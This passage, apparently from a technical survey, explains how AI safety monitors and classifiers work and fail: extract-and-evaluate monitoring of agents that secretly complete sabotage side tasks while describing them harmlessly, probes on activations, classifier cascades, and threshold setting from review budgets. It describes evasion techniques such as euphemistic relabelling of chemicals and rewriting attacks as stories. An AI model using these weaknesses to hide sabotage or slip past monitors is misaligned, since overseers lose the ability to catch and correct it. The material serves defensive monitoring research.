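Two people checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs. In about 85% of them, the guard argued for each side as intended and then chose one. In about 15%, the written comparison reached a different conclusion from the label. The comparison favoured the correct side in about 80% of cases, while the labels were right about 86% of the time, judging by the guard's error rates on the full test set. The label therefore depends partly on something other than the written argument.

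ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a guard without reasoning. Islam and colleagues report error rates only at the default threshold, so it is unknown whether arguing for both sides prevents the loss of recall at a 1% false alarm rate. In the earlier experiment, having Llama 3 8B list reasons for both labels recovered only a small part of that loss.

### Selecting the evidence before judging it

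A monitor can quote suspicious sentences from an agent's reasoning and still give the agent a low suspicion score. Aether, a research group, often saw this in records from *CoT Red-Handed*, where Arnav and colleagues had agents solve a programming problem while secretly completing a side task.

Aether's remedy, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, splits the work between separate models. An extractor reads the problem, the agent's code and its reasoning, and picks out at least five quotes. A judge is then given only the problem and the quotes, and scores the run from 0 to 100. Because the judge isn't given the extractor's own score, it can't simply adopt the extractor's conclusion. It also reads much less of the agent's account of its work.

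The table shows how much this raised the share of side tasks caught, in percentage points, compared with the best monitor from the original study at a 1% false alarm rate. A side task counts as subtle if a monitor that reads only the agent's actions catches it less than half the time.

| Extractor | Judge | All side tasks | Subtle | Not subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 | +18.2 | −0.3 |
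| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | +27.3 | +38.1 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini | Not tested | +27.8 | Not tested |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because the original monitors also used GPT-4.1 mini. The larger gains in the second row may come partly from the stronger judge, since nobody tested GPT-4.1 on the full records. Aether first published an overall gain of 23.7 points for the first row, then corrected it to 12.0 after finding bugs in its code.

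Simpler changes to the original monitor helped less. Asking for the quotes before the score made no significant difference. Showing the monitor more of the agent's real instructions and telling it to look for departures from them helped somewhat, but much less than using two models. Part of the gain from using two models could still come from the judge's instructions, which define the points on the scale and call for non-round scores to avoid the coarse steps described earlier.

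The remaining misses came mostly from the extractor. One side task was to make the program at least twice as long as necessary, and agents described this in harmless terms, such as adding comments for clarity. The extractor often left those sentences out, so the judge had nothing to find. Aether suggests running several extractors, since a single unambiguous quote should be enough for the judge. That would help only if the extractors overlook different passages.

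Each of these problems took a single step to solve. Quotes from a long record can leave out the context that explains an unusual action, so the judge may flag honest work. Selecting passages still worked best in most of the later less-is-more experiments, which used longer tasks.

Giving a classifier more text can also improve its evidence, if the added text explains the rest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Attackers told the chatbot to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that saw only the answer did not flag it. The researchers replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that reads the answer together with its prompt.

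They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of real conversations in WildChat and paid people to attack them. The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the new one had two in 226,000. At the old rate, the new system would have had about four, so the difference could be chance. The new system also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, which suggests its lower failure rate didn't come from flagging more.

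### Reading a model's activations

A probe doesn't write a verdict or any reasoning. It reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and turns them into a score. A linear probe, the simplest kind, uses a weighted sum:

score for a token = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Like LLaDA-Guard, a probe doesn't choose between label words, so it can't favour a word for being more common. It also can't generate a justification for allowing a request, although it can still learn to favour one verdict from its training data.

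A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the chatbot has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The difficulty is combining the token scores into one score for the whole text. Suppose a prompt has 995 harmless tokens that score 0.01 and five consecutive dangerous ones that score 0.90. The average is 0.014, barely above the score of a harmless token. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) instead uses the highest value of a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. In this example, that value is 0.87.

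The researchers trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and measured the share of harmful prompts caught at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The probe with the running average did better than a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the chatbot, but worse than one that costs 9% as much. Retraining only the last layer of the chatbot's model worked about as well as using a separate classifier a quarter of the chatbot's size. These costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

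Taking the maximum score over many tokens creates another problem, because a long harmless text has more chances to produce a high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories.

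| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Probe with short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

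The third probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It solved most of the problem with long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short ones. It still missed more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks. That miss rate is a reason for caution about the claim in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output.

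The two Gemini models also differ in vigilance, even with reasoning. Pro missed more attacks than Flash in all five attack sets and raised fewer false alarms in all four harmless ones. On short attacks and harmless security questions, they distinguished attacks from harmless prompts about equally well (d′ was 2.49 for Pro and 2.44 for Flash). Pro's criterion was 0.25 and Flash's was −0.15, so Pro's extra misses on those prompts came from a tendency to answer "benign".

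### Combining probes with classifiers

A probe uses less compute than a language model, so it can screen every prompt and leave only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. The prompts between the thresholds can include some that the probe alone would have let through, so the language model can catch some of the probe's misses as well as clear its false alarms.

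When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. The weights count a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses. How much a single miss counts relative to a single false alarm depends on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, each miss counts about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

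Anthropic's production system combines scores instead of handing over the decision. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe reads every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two detectors' log odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the weighted sum is 0.65. With a threshold of zero, the system would block the exchange even though the classifier alone would have cleared it. In auto mode, by contrast, the reasoning stage can clear an alarm by itself.

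Combining scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's and small classifier's scores agreed less than those of two classifiers. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe and small classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers combined. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they tested on, which could make the result look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

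In a month of real traffic, the production system would have refused 0.05% of queries. An earlier two-stage system without probes refused 0.036%, so the system with probes did not have the lowest false-alarm rate. Attackers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier one. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures, so this is little evidence that the new system is harder to break.

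The cost saving is much clearer. The production system needs about an eighth of the computing power of the earlier one, and according to Anthropic it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, down from 23.7% for the first generation. An operator could use that saving to run a stronger classifier on the suspicious cases.

These systems look for dangerous requests and answers, so their results may not carry over to sabotage by agents. The study of monitors that use less compute also didn't test the probes against attackers who knew about them and adapted.

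### Setting a threshold from a review budget

Anthropic's researchers set thresholds by choosing how much harmless traffic a classifier may flag. An operator can calculate that share from how many records its reviewers have time to read. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent tasks a day and its reviewers can read 100 records a day. If sabotage is very rare, almost every flag will be a false alarm, so the monitor can flag about 0.2% of honest runs.

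The operator then draws 20,000 recent runs at random and has the monitor score them. Since 0.2% of 20,000 is 40, the operator sets the threshold at the 40th-highest score. Reviewers should first read the runs above it and remove any real sabotage, because harmful runs in the sample raise the threshold and make the monitor miss similar ones later.

With a sample of this size, the threshold could plausibly produce an average of 71 to 133 flags a day. With a sample of 2,000 runs, the threshold would be the fourth-highest score, and the range would be 27 to 219. If the reviewers can't handle more than 100 flags a day, the operator can instead use the 28th-highest score of the 20,000, which would give about 70 a day on average, and very probably no more than 100.

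The next step is to measure recall at the chosen threshold, using attacks that were not used to set it. Suppose the monitor catches 130 of 200 test attacks, or 65%, with the threshold at the 40th-highest score. If one run in 10,000 is sabotage, the monitor catches about three of the five cases a day. Only about 3% of the flags are correct, but the review budget allows for that.

We can use the same figures to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Suppose a threshold that produces 200 flags a day would raise recall to 72%. The extra 100 reviews would catch 0.35 more cases a day, or one for about every 285 reviews. Hiring more reviewers makes sense if catching one more case of sabotage is worth paying for about 285 reviews.

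The operator can also use the sample to compare remedies, such as turning reasoning off, averaging scores, or using a pair of models to extract and judge quotes. Each remedy gets its own threshold from the same 20,000 runs, and the best one catches the most test attacks within the budget. A monitor that only scores runs as more suspicious across the board gains nothing, because its threshold rises to keep the number of flags the same.

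The comparison also shows when scores are too coarse. If 300 of the sampled runs tie for the highest score, flagging them all would send reviewers 750 records a day. The operator could break the ties with a second score, such as the one the monitor gives with reasoning off.

A threshold stays valid only while the traffic and the monitor stay the same. The operator has to repeat the procedure after changing the model, its instructions or the tasks the agents do. The operator also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged runs to check whether the monitor catches real attacks as often as it catches test attacks.
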